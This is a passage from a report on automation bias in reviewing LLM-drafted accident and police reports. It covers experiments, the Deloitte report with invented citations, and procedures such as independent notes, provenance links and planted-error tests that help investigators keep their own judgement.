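When the 5 was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague finished an average of 1.39 points from the fair mark, compared with 1.59 for those who thought it came from AI. That difference is about 14%, or 22% after Goulas and colleagues adjusted for the teachers' subject, region and other characteristics. When the 5 was too generous, teachers finished nearly two points from the fair mark, and the supposed source made no significant difference.

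The suggested mark may have influenced teachers more than the label showing its source. Teachers had the correct answers and a suggested mark that was three points off, yet their final marks were still off by an average of 1.4 to 1.9 points. Some of that gap may reflect their own standards, such as giving credit for effort, and no group marked the same work without a suggested mark. But if editors fail to fully correct a wrong draft no matter who wrote it, agencies should also worry about drafts from hurried colleagues, and hiding which drafts came from AI would not solve the problem.

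It is unclear why teachers deferred to the harsh AI mark. The statistical analysis attributes most of the effect to teachers crediting the AI system with greater ability. But the paper also reports that, after marking, teachers rated the AI grader's ability below the human's for both harsh and generous marks. The effect appeared among younger teachers, those with higher degrees and those confident with technology, though the differences between groups were uncertain. This is weak evidence that an agency should be cautious about giving the review of AI drafts to its most technically confident investigator.

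The teachers had no student to face, and finishing the survey earned a charity 50 cents. An investigator reviewing the rail paragraph would have much more at stake but no list showing which of its claims were right.

### Remembering the draft as if it were the evidence

Editors can correct a draft only by comparing it with something else, often their memory of the evidence. Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, tested whether an AI-generated report can change that memory. Theirs is the closest experiment to an investigator reading an AI draft. The 432 participants first read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident. A day later, some read an accurate AI-generated police report of it and others read one with false details. They all then took memory tests and rated their perceptions of the incident.

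The false details significantly impaired people's memory of the incident and influenced how they perceived it, especially if they identified strongly with the police. Spearing's team also tested two safeguards, having people actively look for errors in the report and having them watch footage from the officer's body camera. They describe these as largely effective in the article, but as only partial protection in a conference summary, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026). Either description implies that some people would still remember things that did not happen.

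Like investigators, who know an accident from its file, these participants had not seen the incident and knew it only from an earlier document. But they had read one account once, while an investigator may work with the same evidence for months and so remember it better. The investigator will also forget more over those months than the participants could in a day. Nobody has tested which effect is stronger.

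False details in a report by a person can mislead readers as well. In two experiments, *Believing is Seeing* (Jones, Crozier and Strange, 2017) tested people's memory of an event after giving them body-camera footage, an officer's misleading report, or both. The report misled people even when the footage did not support it, according to Discover Magazine's *Even with police body cam footage witnesses can be misled*. The later result for footage therefore seems a little optimistic. An investigator who replays a bridge or cockpit recording after reading an AI draft will probably correct some false memories, but she may also hear what the draft led her to expect.

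Warnings seem to protect people less than giving them something to do. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested AI labels on 1,601 Americans and found that the labels did not make the messages less persuasive. *Countering AI-Generated Misinformation With Pre-Emptive Source Discreditation and Debunking* reports two experiments with 1,223 people, in which a misleading AI-generated article influenced readers' reasoning whether they thought a person or an AI had written it. Warning readers beforehand made them trust AI text less in general but did not significantly reduce the article's influence, and a disclaimer did not help either. Correcting the false information afterwards did reduce its influence.

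A "check carefully" banner above an AI draft is therefore unlikely to help investigators much. Looking for specific errors worked better in Spearing's experiment, and a correction works only after somebody has found the error. In the rail case, a colleague could help the team more by pointing out that the inspection never measured the handbrake's grip than by reminding them that LLMs make mistakes.

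### Police reports drafted by AI

American police forces already use AI to draft incident reports. Ferguson (2025) explains in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports* that an LLM turns the audio from an officer's body camera into a draft, and the officer fills in some missing facts and submits the edited version as the official account. The market leader is Draft One, made by the body-camera company Axon, according to Criminal Legal News' *Generative Suspicion*. Because the system works from audio, anything silent that nobody mentioned gets into the report only if the officer adds it. The draft would omit a suspect's nod or a hand moving towards a pocket, and an officer who treats the draft as complete may not think to add it.

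AI-drafted police reports have not clearly saved time, although the prospect of doing so makes them attractive. The ACLU, an American civil liberties organisation that campaigns against them, cites an early study that found no saving. That is plausible if officers take as long to correct a draft as they would to write the report themselves, but a force whose officers hardly read the drafts would presumably save time.

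According to the ACLU, more recent research by criminologists found that experienced police managers rated AI-assisted reports significantly worse on accuracy, with an estimated effect that would move a typical report from about the 50th percentile to the 36th. The ratings measured perceived accuracy, not errors, and the result was only moderately strong statistically (p = 0.038). Still, it suggests that fluent AI text doesn't fool everyone. The managers apparently noticed a problem, perhaps because they had read thousands of ordinary reports and were judging the text instead of trying to finish it.

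To count errors in AI-drafted reports, a police force has to know which reports AI drafted, and some do not. Departments in Lafayette, Indiana, and Fort Collins, Colorado, switched off the default settings that disclosed AI use, according to the publication Policing Insight. Some police chiefs whose forces used Draft One could not tell which reports it had drafted, because officers pasted its text into reports marked as their own. The pasted text carried no disclaimer and left no audit trail. These chiefs cannot compare the error rates of AI-drafted and ordinary reports, or find the other affected cases after discovering a fault in the software.

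Safety investigators could paste text just as easily, but their work differs from police reporting. A police officer usually writes about an event she took part in, and her report may be the only official record of it. Prosecutors use the report to decide on charges, and defence lawyers have a reason to look for mistakes in it. A safety investigator was not at the accident and does not aim to blame anyone. She works with colleagues for months, drawing on many sources, and the affected organisations usually comment on the draft before publication.

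Those extra readers and sources give a safety agency more chances to catch a false detail. But a police draft mostly recounts what people said and did in one encounter, while the analysis in an accident report has to explain why something happened, so it contains more of the linking claims that caused the trouble in the rail paragraph. The police results on time and accuracy are therefore weak evidence of how an AI-drafted safety analysis would perform. The problem of pasted text is much more likely to apply to safety agencies, since it depends on office software and busy people.

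### When the changed memory belongs to a witness

The ACLU argues that some problems with AI-drafted police reports, including the contamination of officers' memories, cannot be solved even in theory. Spearing's results suggest the ACLU is too pessimistic about the size of the effect, because both safeguards reduced it. But part of the objection still holds, because once an officer has read the draft, nobody can find out what she would have written without it.

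Safety investigators run the same risk if they show witnesses an AI summary of their interviews, or question them again with a draft account in front of them. Suppose the shunter reads that he forgot the handbrake and says at his second interview, "I must have forgotten it." The investigators now seem to have a confession as well as the brake's position. If they had thought he was equally likely to have forgotten the brake or applied it, and a shunter who forgot would be four times as likely to say this as one who did not, his statement should raise the probability that he forgot from 50% to 80%. But if reading the draft would have led him to say it in either case, the probability should stay at 50%. The transcript would be the same either way, so a later reader could not tell how much weight his statement deserves without knowing what he had read first.

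People also change their accounts to fit records that are more reliable than an AI draft. Adams, Paterson and MacDougall (2020), in *Law and (rec)order*, had 97 students wear chest cameras while they watched a simulated theft in virtual reality. A week later, half gave a statement. All of them then watched either their own footage or an unrelated control video and gave a final account. One participant removed every detail about a drug deal to match the footage, according to the University of Sydney (2020). When it is important to know how a witness experienced the event, the researchers suggest taking a first statement before the witness sees the recording.

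That deletion removed information an accident investigator might need, even if it made the statement more accurate. A pilot's false belief that an alarm was sounding could explain what she did next. An investigator who had only her corrected account would see no reason for her actions.

An AI system that talks to witnesses may affect them more directly. The Police Professional article *Should AI be helping police with their inquiries?* describes ongoing research in which people recalled less accurately, and made more errors, after using AI systems that agreed with their accounts and elaborated on them. Agencies that use AI only to transcribe interviews avoid this problem during the interview, but they could still cause it later by sending a witness a polished summary to sign.

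An investigator's memory usually matters less as evidence, because she can return to the recording or the logbook, but it still guides what she says in meetings. She may tell colleagues that the shunter complained of tiredness when that detail came from the draft, much as the airline pilots misremembered the signs of an engine fire. Her colleagues could check the interview, but they would need a reason to doubt her, since she was there.

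Some evidence exists only as an investigator's observation at the scene, such as how a lever felt or how the wreckage lay before the recovery crew moved it. Suppose the fitter's note on the rail accident says only "handbrake off". Weeks later, after reading the draft, he remembers that the wheel turned freely, as it would if nobody had applied the brake. The railway has scrapped the wagon by then, so he cannot test the wheel again to check whether his memory comes from the scene or from the draft.

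## Why later reviewers can miss the same error

A report on the runaway wagon, including the fitter's doubtful memory of the brake wheel, would have to get past a colleague, one or more managers, the organisations involved and the people who approve it for publication. An error reaches the public only if all of them miss it, which is more likely than it sounds because many of them see only the text of the draft.

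### What each reviewer sees

Agencies differ in the details, but reviewers typically have the following to work with.

| Reviewer | What they have | What they can catch | What tends to get past them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague or internal reviewer | The draft and the evidence file | Almost anything, if they open the file | Errors in passages they do not check |
| Managers and commissioners | The text and the investigators' answers | Contradictions, and findings that do not follow | A false statement that fits the rest |
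| Involved organisations | The draft, their own records and their own staff | Errors about their people and equipment | Errors about others, or in their own favour |
| Foreign governments (aviation) | The draft and what their representatives saw | Technical errors about aircraft their industry built | Errors about the local airline or airport |
| Board members at a public meeting | The text and a staff presentation | Gaps that a member thinks to ask about | Evidence that staff left out |

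Just from reading the AI paragraph about the wagon, a manager who knew about wagon inspections could question whether an inspection had "ruled out a mechanical fault". She would need the shunter's interview to see that he had given a fuller answer than "could not account for his actions". The paragraph doesn't mention the two track workers, so she would have to think to ask who else had been in the siding.

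A human author can also leave out the track workers. But an author who has worked through the file can usually answer a manager's question about it, while an investigator who mainly edited an AI draft may answer from the draft. The manager then hears the same claim twice and mistakes the repetition for confirmation.

Reviewers can end up relying on a summary instead of the evidence before anyone writes the report. If an ATSB team used an AI summary to prepare the case it presents to managers, both the team and the managers would start without whatever the summary left out.

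### When two reviews are worth little more than one

The number of errors that survive a chain of reviewers depends on how far their misses overlap. For two reviewers,

share both miss = share the first misses × share of those the second also misses

Suppose two reviewers each miss half the errors in a report. If their misses are independent, the second catches half of the errors the first missed, and a quarter of all the errors remain (0.5 × 0.5). If they miss exactly the same errors, the second catches nothing new and half remain (0.5 × 1).

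Reviewers who never speak to each other can still miss the same errors, because some errors are harder to see than others. Suppose half the errors are easy and each reviewer misses 10% of them, while the other half are hard and each reviewer misses 90%. Each reviewer working alone would miss half of all the errors. But the errors left after the first review are mostly hard ones, so the second reviewer catches only 18% of them.

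| Errors left out of 100 after | One reviewer | Two reviewers | Three reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent misses | 50 | 25 | 12.5 |
| Half easy, half hard | 50 | 41 | 36.5 |
| Identical misses | 50 | 50 | 50 |

These numbers are invented, but they show why an agency can't judge the quality of its review by how many reviewers signed off. The cost of a third reviewer is the same in every row.

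A shared draft increases the overlap because everyone reads the same selection of facts. Shared tools also increase it. If a reviewer asks the LLM that wrote the wagon paragraph to check it, the LLM may well accept its own reasoning, and a different LLM given the same summary will also lack the information about the track workers.

Reviewers may also check less carefully because they think somebody else has already checked. Suppose one careful reviewer would catch 50% of the errors, but two reviewers who rely on each other catch only 30% each. Even if their misses are independent, the two together would miss 49 out of 100 errors (0.7 × 0.7), almost as many as the 50 the careful reviewer would miss alone.

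### A second person at the same screen

Skitka's flying experiment with 144 students partly tested whether a second person helps. Forty-eight students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. In each pair, the pilot steered and pressed the response buttons. The co-pilot helped watch the gauges and map, and also had 75 multiplication problems to solve, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. The researchers told both students that they were responsible for monitoring.

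Across the whole experiment, participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to announce and followed an average of 3.25 of its six wrong instructions. Skitka found no significant difference between pairs and individuals. The journal version, *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000), likewise reported that teams and individuals were equally likely to make both kinds of error.

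If each member of a pair had independently missed 1.85 of the six events, or about 31%, both would have missed the same event only about 10% of the time, or about 0.6 of the six. With 48 crews of each kind, an improvement that large would probably have shown up.

This may be because both students watched the same screen and saw the same prompts, or because the arithmetic took up the co-pilot's attention. Each student may also have left some of the watching to the other. Skitka cites earlier research in which people watching for brief flashes in groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people watching alone. Her own experiment could not separate these explanations.

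In a companion experiment published in 2001, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots in crews of two. The pilots still made automation errors. The researchers did not test pilots flying alone, so the experiment cannot show whether having a second pilot reduced the errors.

These results apply best to two busy colleagues who read the same AI draft together. They apply much less to a reviewer who has several days and starts from the evidence file. That reviewer can look at evidence the author did not, which the co-pilot had little chance to do.

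### How Deloitte's report passed

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consultancy Deloitte to review its system for enforcing welfare recipients' obligations. The A$440,000 report contained three academic references that did not exist and an invented quotation from a court judgment, according to *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* (Tadros and Karp, 2025). The surviving letters and emails give an unusually detailed account of how such errors got through, although this was not an accident report.

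The department had agreed that Deloitte could use an LLM to analyse computer code. In a letter that the Department of Finance later released, Deloitte said its team had also used LLMs for two "publishing related tasks" at the end of the project: shortening a summary of a court case, and completing and formatting the citations. An LLM completing a citation may supply a title or page number that nobody gave it, though both tasks probably seemed clerical.

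Deloitte wrote that its staff reviewed the output and corrected some errors but did not find them all. Emails released by the client, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, show that an official then sent Deloitte a list of 12 "formatting issues" on 1 July 2025, three days before the final report was due. Nine concerned broken web links in the footnotes.

Someone at the department tested links, but the invented works that later caused the trouble were books and journal articles cited without links. To catch them, the official would have had to search for each title, and nothing on the list suggests that anyone saw the footnotes as more than a formatting job.

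A welfare academic outside both organisations noticed the errors after publication and told a journalist. A legal scholar confirmed that she had not written two works the report attributed to her. The welfare academic also objected that Deloitte had cited a real article, under the wrong title, in support of a view the article argued against. A reader would need to know the article to notice that it had been misrepresented, and a link checker would not detect this.

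Deloitte planned to tell the journalist that it stood by its work and that "a few titles did not fully match" their sources. Five days later, the journalist reported the false quotation as well. Deloitte had attributed it to paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order that had no such paragraphs, and had misspelt the judge's name.

Even a deliberate search for bad references gave inconsistent results. A spreadsheet in the department's files marks each footnote as accurate or in need of review. Five footnotes give the same wrong number for an Ombudsman's report, but the spreadsheet marks three of them for review and two as accurate.

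Deloitte has given two accounts of its review. In September 2025 it wrote that staff had reviewed the AI output in line with their training. In October its chief executive, Joanne Gorton, apologised in a letter to the department that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025). Both accounts could be true if staff did some checking but less than the firm required. The correspondence does not establish that Deloitte and the department each assumed the other had checked the sources.

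A client can't focus its checks on the parts of a report where AI was used unless it knows which parts those are. Deloitte had told the finance officials that its client, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, knew the cause of the errors. In letters released separately, the department replied that nobody had ever told it that AI was the cause, and asked for the final payment of A$97,587 back.

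Deloitte's chief risk officer then ordered a new review, and the firm sent a corrected version on 26 September. Tadros and Karp counted more than a dozen deleted references and footnotes to nonexistent sources, while the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations described "a small number of corrections". The department's web page for the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) records another replacement on 3 February 2026 for "identified corrections", which may or may not have been related to AI. By December 2025, finance officials were reviewing Deloitte's place on the government's list of approved suppliers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025).

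Deloitte maintains that the corrections did not change its findings. The case is therefore evidence that false supporting material can pass a review, not that a false conclusion did. Similar errors in an accident report might be harder to correct, because people outside the investigation cannot check a witness's remark against a confidential interview the way a scholar can check whether a cited book exists.

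### Parties with a reason to object

Some of the people who read a draft accident report stand to lose if it is wrong, and they know things the investigators do not. A consultant's report for a client may lack this protection. Australia's Ombudsman, who examined the same welfare system, works under a similar rule. The Ombudsman cannot criticise a department in a report without first letting it make submissions, according to a document from the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations.

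If the shunter's union received the wagon draft, it would very likely dispute the claim that he forgot the handbrake. It might ask who else was in the siding and whether anybody had tested the brake. Its representatives would start out believing the paragraph was wrong, even if they trusted AI or didn't know an LLM had written it. A tired colleague would start out believing it was right, so the representatives should be less likely to miss the same errors she does.

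The wagon's owner has the opposite interest. If the draft states that an inspection "ruled out a mechanical fault", the owner has no reason to question it, even if its own engineers have doubts about the brakes. Comments from both the union and the owner are therefore worth more than two comments from organisations on the same side. A union can be wrong, and a manufacturer may fight a correct finding, so the investigators still have to settle each objection by going back to the evidence.

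The parties' comments on a draft report are least likely to catch an error that harms none of the people commenting. For example, the draft may wrongly blame a pilot who died and whose family has no technical adviser, or it may miss a hazard that no party knew about or that every party would prefer to leave alone. Short comment deadlines weaken this check further, and confidentiality keeps the draft away from outside experts like the academic who caught Deloitte's errors.

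No known study has measured how many errors in AI drafts the parties to an accident investigation would catch. Their knowledge and incentives are a strong reason to consult them, but mainly for catching errors that harm the interests of one of the parties.

### How review changes over months

Accident investigators work at a pace closer to that of nuclear regulators than to that of pilots. Nuclear regulators may spend months on one technical review and years on a licence. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, argues that AI could change the character of this work so gradually that reviewers would hardly notice.

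The process Stein describes starts when reviewers check a usually reliable tool less and less, and eventually treat the absence of a warning as evidence that there is no problem. Reviewers at each stage expect someone at another stage to have looked at the source documents, and staff who no longer do the routine analysis lose the skill to notice the tool's errors. The paperwork still looks complete at every step. Stein thinks a bad tool is less dangerous than a usually reliable one in this respect, because the institution would stop using the bad one.

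Stein also sees advantages in slow review. Reviewers are under less time pressure, later reviewers can catch what earlier ones missed, and having to justify a decision in writing makes people engage with the evidence. That last benefit disappears if they paste in the AI system's reasoning as the justification.

He offers no new data, and calls the paper's contribution "anticipatory" because nuclear regulators have so far made little use of AI for review. He draws his support from other fields, including the case of the US Patriot missile system, whose operators shot down two friendly aircraft in Iraq in 2003 and killed three people. A later analysis attributed this to unwarranted trust in the system's classification of targets, which poor training had encouraged. This is good evidence that an organisation can keep a human formally in charge while the machine effectively decides. But the missile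 crews had seconds to act, so we can't infer from this case what happens to a reviewer over two years.

The cockpit experiments can't show it either, since they lasted only an hour or two. An agency would have to follow the same reviewers for much longer to test Stein's prediction. It is plausible because every step has some support elsewhere, but nobody has observed the whole sequence in a safety agency.

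### Old errors in new tools

An error can also affect later investigations, because investigators search the coded records of old accidents. If an LLM proposes the wrong codes and a reviewer accepts them, the mistakes enter the records that later tools search or are trained on.

If an agency stored uncorrected codes as unreliable as GPT-4o's inattention codes in Liu's test, about four in five of the cases found in a search for inattention would be miscoded. A new tool might then suggest inattention for the next accident because the database contained so many similar cases. An investigator who looked up those cases would find what seemed to be dozens of separate confirmations, although they all came from one model's tendency to assign that code.

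Parts of this loop already exist. New Zealand's investigators have a system that searches their old reports, and researchers have trained and tested models on the codes in accident databases. But there is no known case in which AI-generated codes misled a later accident investigation, and no agency is known to add such codes to its records without review.

The loop might not make the records worse, since human coders have habits too, and GPT-4o's average score in Liu's test was slightly higher than the experts'. The danger is that one model repeats the same mistake, which then looks like a trend in a count of causes. When a hundred coders make different mistakes, some of those mistakes cancel out. Corrections are also likely to lag. The Australian department could replace Deloitte's report on its website, but an agency that changes a finding also has to correct the coded record, and then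 every tool that has already used it.

Loss of skill would make such errors harder to notice. Stein gives the example of Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The crew did not make the manual recovery the situation required. Stein warns against reducing the accident to automation bias. The crew was also flying under extreme pressure, so the accident is only a loose parallel to weighing evidence at a desk.

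No known study has tested whether investigators get worse at analysis after years of editing AI drafts. Their skills might even improve if an AI tool did the typing and left them more time with the wreckage and the witnesses, but that depends on which work the agency hands over. The short reports that are easiest to automate are probably also where many new investigators learn to build an argument from evidence. An agency that automated these reports might see no harm for years, until the investigators who had missed that practice became its reviewers.

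## Working procedures that protect independent judgement

An agency can do most to prevent automation bias before anyone has read the AI system's answer. Once the answer has circulated, colleagues may misremember it as evidence, and the managers who approve the report may see little else. The simplest safeguards therefore have investigators form their own view before they see the AI system's answer. Others make an AI draft easier to check, or measure how well people check it. Researchers have tested a few of these procedures on students, technicians and online workers, but no known experiment has tested any of them on accident investigators working with AI drafts.

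### Writing down a view first

Each investigator reads the early evidence alone and writes a dated note listing the possible causes, how likely each seems, and which evidence to request before it disappears. The team compares notes and requests the evidence before opening the AI system's suggestions. If the ferry investigators had worked this way, one of them might have asked for the engine control unit's log on the first evening. The notes also record what the investigators thought without AI, which they cannot reconstruct after reading an AI-generated draft.

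Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested something similar on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at a photograph of a meal, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates from about ten options, and then chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI advised them, but it failed to recognise the right ingredient in a quarter of the meals. In some designs, people saw the advice and the reasons for it immediately. In three others, they either made a first choice that they could change after seeing the advice, waited 30 seconds for it, or clicked a button to see it. Psychologists call these measures cognitive forcing functions because they interrupt quick judgements.

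| Share who picked the right ingredient to remove | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the advice was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

People followed 64% of the wrong advice when they saw it immediately and 48% under the forcing designs. This improvement recovered less than half of the accuracy they had lost because of the wrong advice.

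The forcing designs made almost no difference to accuracy over all the meals, so they may have made people less accurate when the advice was right. Judging by the averages, people picked the right ingredient for about 72% of those meals with immediate advice and about 67% with a forcing design. This five-point gap may be due to chance, but if it is real, forcing would lower total accuracy with any AI system that was wrong less than about a fifth of the time (5 ÷ (5 + 19)). An agency might still accept a few extra errors on routine points to catch more wrong causes.

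The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment provides no evidence that committing to an answer works better than a 30-second wait. The benefit depended somewhat on the person. The share who got both choices right despite wrong advice rose from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy hard thinking and from 3% to 6% among the rest, though the smaller rise could be chance. Both groups improved by similar amounts on the choice of ingredient alone. Participants who trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong.

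An investigator who has written down a cause after two days' work may be more reluctant to drop it than someone who has spent seconds guessing about a plate of food. MacLean's investigators seemed to defend a suspicion after arguing for it in their own words. The note should therefore list several possible causes without choosing one.

Separate notes from several people are more useful than notes from one. Harvard's *Pooling doctors’ diagnoses could improve accuracy* describes a study in which researchers combined separate diagnoses into ranked lists. Individual doctors and trainees were right in 62.5% of cases, pairs in 75.1% and groups of nine in 85.6%. Groups also did better than specialists on cases in the specialists' field. Blanchard et al. (2024), in *Collective intelligence increases diagnostic accuracy in a general practice setting*, also found a benefit when a computer combined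 general practitioners' diagnoses, using data from 260 doctors who had read nine written cases and 30 who had seen twelve actors playing patients.

Medical cases usually have one diagnosis, while an accident can have many contributing factors. An investigation team should therefore keep every plausible factor from its members' notes instead of voting on them. If only one person suspected a ferry's engine control, for example, a vote would exclude it.

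The notes might take each investigator an hour or two. No safety agency is known to require them before staff use an AI tool. The nearest proposal is in Flight Safety Foundation's *Data and AI for Operational Safety* (2026), a discussion paper based on a forum of about 240 aviation professionals. It recommends running AI alongside existing methods at first and comparing the results before relying more on AI.

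An investigation team could protect its independent judgement by keeping the AI system's hypotheses sealed until the team had agreed on its own findings. The team would get no help from those hypotheses in the early days, when a missed lead does the most harm. But the agency would build up a record of how the system performed on open cases, where the system could not have learned the answer from a published report.

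### Asking the machine to criticise

An AI system can also respond to a human analysis instead of supplying one. *Introducing expert critiquing systems* (Hagglund, 1993) describes systems that compare a user's proposed decision with the known circumstances, point out possible risks, and suggest improvements and alternatives. Because investigators must produce their analysis first, the system cannot anchor them at the start.

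Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995), in *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, tested a critiquing system on medical technologists identifying antibodies. Over four cases, technologists who used the system misdiagnosed significantly less often than those who worked without computer support. A difference that large would arise by chance less than five times in a million.

This is strong evidence that criticism helps, but because the comparison group had no computer support, it doesn't show that criticism works better than a proposed answer. Antibody identification is also a narrow task with agreed rules, and a system programmed with them can detect a skipped step. An LLM commenting on a ferry accident has no such rules to work from.

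An investigator may decide that her analysis is sound because the LLM raised no objection, which would be a new form of omission error. She can reduce this risk by giving the LLM the original documents instead of a summary and asking it to list every document in the file that conflicts with the finding, with page numbers. A general question such as "Is this analysis correct?" invites approval. If the LLM lists something irrelevant, she loses about ten minutes checking it.

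Some consultants already recommend having AI argue against a team's conclusions, but nobody is known to have tested this in an accident investigation. The main drawback is that investigators still have to write the analysis, so the procedure is better suited to agencies that want to reduce errors than to those that want to produce reports faster.

### Three tests and a list of rivals

The ATSB's existing method guards against some of the errors an AI draft can introduce. Its investigators consider whether a proposed factor existed, whether it had an influence, and whether it is important enough to analyse and report.

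The AI-generated paragraph about the runaway wagon fails the existence test. It states that fatigue caused the shunter to forget the handbrake, but nobody has established that he was tired. An investigator who applies the tests in order has to stop there, before considering whether fatigue had any influence. The ATSB's rule that the team agrees on its findings before anyone writes the analysis gives further protection, as long as nobody asks an LLM for a draft before the team has agreed.

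But the three tests apply only to factors that somebody has proposed. To widen the search, the team can list at least two alternative explanations for each suggested cause. Before looking for evidence, it can write down what would refute each one, so that nobody can reinterpret an awkward result later. Evidence that fits every explanation equally well shouldn't count in favour of any of them.

Doctors use similar procedures. Buçinca and colleagues mention checklists, pauses before a diagnosis, and asking a doctor to explicitly rule out an alternative. They cite medical studies in which using such steps during a decision improved accuracy more than teaching doctors about bias did. No known study has measured how listing rival causes affects investigators who have seen an AI suggestion. Making the list takes perhaps an hour, but obtaining the evidence may take weeks if a component has to be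 tested.

### Links from claims to evidence

A draft is easier to check if each factual statement links to a page, a moment in a recording or a line of data. The reviewer can then open the link and remove or rewrite any statement the source doesn't support. Provenance is the recorded link from a statement to its evidence and to the person or tool that produced the statement. It helps most when a draft contains invented details or when reviewers remember the draft instead of the evidence.

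*Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (Mascia, Pietrantuono and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses reports sent voluntarily to NASA by pilots, controllers and other aviation workers. An analyst chooses an outcome, such as a diversion, and an LLM generates a set of contributing conditions and a story that connects them. The system then links the scenario to the most similar real reports from a set it did not use for generation.

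Those links lead to precedents, which can help an analyst who wants to know whether something similar has happened before. An investigator needs to know whether it happened in this accident. A draft finding that the shunter forgot the handbrake could link to fifty real cases of forgotten handbrakes without containing any evidence about this shunter.

The system also gives each scenario a plausibility score. The score depends on how many combinations of the proposed conditions have appeared at least once in past reports with the same outcome. A combination that occurred once counts as much as one that occurred a thousand times, so the score is not a probability. The paper gives two formulas for the score as if they were equal, but for its example one gives 1.5 and the other about 0.67. An investigator who saw either number beside a proposed cause would have trouble knowing how to use it.

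The best LLM-only version produced invalid output 13% of the time, for example by leaving out the requested outcome. A combined version removed these failures by having another program choose the conditions before the LLM wrote the story. Mascia and colleagues measured how closely the scenarios resembled real reports but did not ask analysts to use them. It is unknown whether the links help anyone catch an error.

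The paper also contains a source that does not support the text beside it. It reprints a pilot's report of a warning, during an approach, about the slats (movable surfaces on the front of the wing). The explanation underneath describes a crew who could not reduce power while climbing and who lost sight of the runway. It matches several of the codes listed with the report, but hardly anything in the pilot's account. Perhaps somebody mixed up two reports. A reader who only confirmed that a source was there would miss the mismatch, just as the official who tested Deloitte's web links missed the invented books.

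Reviewers therefore need to record more than "source checked". For each claim, they could copy the supporting words from the source and mark the support as full, partial or absent. A reviewer checking the wagon draft this way would find nothing in the inspection record to support "ruled out a mechanical fault".

Links can't reveal evidence that the draft omits, but software could list every document in the file that the draft doesn't cite. The note about the two track workers would appear on this list, and a reviewer could then ask why nobody had used it. The list would be easy to produce, though in a large file most of the uncited documents would be irrelevant.

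Flight Safety Foundation proposes, as one safeguard, keeping the original reports beside AI summaries and classifications. The safeguards its paper lists under traceability repeat its cybersecurity advice word for word, probably because of a copying error, and only the advice to keep audit logs is clearly relevant to traceability.

### One finding from draft to record

The LLM's finding was that the wagon "ran away at 02:14 because the shunter had not applied the handbrake". A reviewer first splits this sentence into claims that could be true or false separately: the wagon left the siding at 02:14, the handbrake was off when it started to move, and the shunter had never put it on.

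She then opens the sources. The track sensor's log supports the time. The fitter saw the handbrake only after the collision, and the shunter never said he had left it off, so neither source establishes the other two claims.

Next she looks for evidence against the finding. According to the site log, the wagon stood on the slope for about an hour after the shunter left it. An unbraked wagon should have rolled away immediately. The handbrake could have held it, but an engineer tells her that the air brake could also have done so until the air leaked out. The delay is therefore compatible with every explanation, and she does not count it as evidence for any of them.

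The team lists the rival causes and the evidence that would count against each one.

| Possible cause | What would count against it | What the investigators find |
|---|---|---|
| The shunter did not apply the handbrake | A witness who saw it on after he left | Neither track worker looked at it |
| He applied it, but it was too weak | A test showing that this brake gripped properly | The railway has scrapped the wagon, and two of five similar wagons fail the test |
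| Somebody released it | Proof that nobody else touched the wagon | Both track workers deny touching it, and no camera covers the siding |

The investigators can calculate that the brake had to hold about 2.9 kilonewtons, the pull of a 24-tonne wagon on a slope of 1 in 80 (24 × 9.81 ÷ 80). The brakes on two of the similar wagons start to slip below that load. This makes it more plausible that the scrapped wagon's brake was weak, but does not prove it.

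The team now applies the ATSB's tests of existence, influence and importance. Whatever the reason, the handbrake was not holding the wagon when it moved, and this let the wagon run away. That failure passes all three tests, so the team records it as a contributing factor. Other wagons certainly had weak brakes, but the team cannot show that a weak brake influenced this accident, so it records them as another factor that increased risk. Fatigue fails the existence test, so the report gives the shunter's hours without claiming that they affected him.

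The revised finding is:

> The handbrake was not holding the wagon when it began to move. Investigators could not determine whether the shunter had left the handbrake off, whether it was on but too weak, or whether somebody had released it.

This version is less satisfying to read than the original, but it leads to a better recommendation. The investigators ask the wagons' owner to test the grip of the handbrakes at each annual inspection, which is worth doing even if the shunter did forget.

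The team keeps the AI sentence, the final wording, the list of sources it opened and the results of the brake tests. It also keeps the reviewer's name, the date, the version of the LLM and the instructions that produced the draft. A later reviewer can then see that the word "because" came from the LLM and why the team removed it. If that version turns out to have a fault, the agency can find the other reports it affected.

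### Planting known errors

An agency can learn more about how many errors its reviewers miss by planting some in a test draft, since a year's corrections include only the errors they caught. A colleague inserts several kinds of error into a draft from a closed investigation, such as a wrong time, a missing witness and a cause stated too firmly. Reviewers who did not work on the case then check the draft against its evidence as they normally would. Airport security uses a similar method when software adds images of fake weapons to X-ray scans of luggage.

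Much of the evidence on automation bias comes from planted errors, such as the six wrong instructions in Skitka's flying experiments. Planting errors is a good way to measure how carefully people check, but no safety agency is known to have done this with AI drafts.

A small test gives only a rough estimate of the share of errors reviewers catch. If they catch 12 of 20 planted errors, their observed catch rate is 60%, but their long-run rate could plausibly be from about 39% to 78%. If they catch 60 of 100, the range narrows to about 50% to 69%. To test that many errors, a small agency would need to combine results over a year or more, or share the test with other agencies.

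The result also allows an estimate of the real errors that remain:

real errors missed = real errors found ÷ catch rate − real errors found

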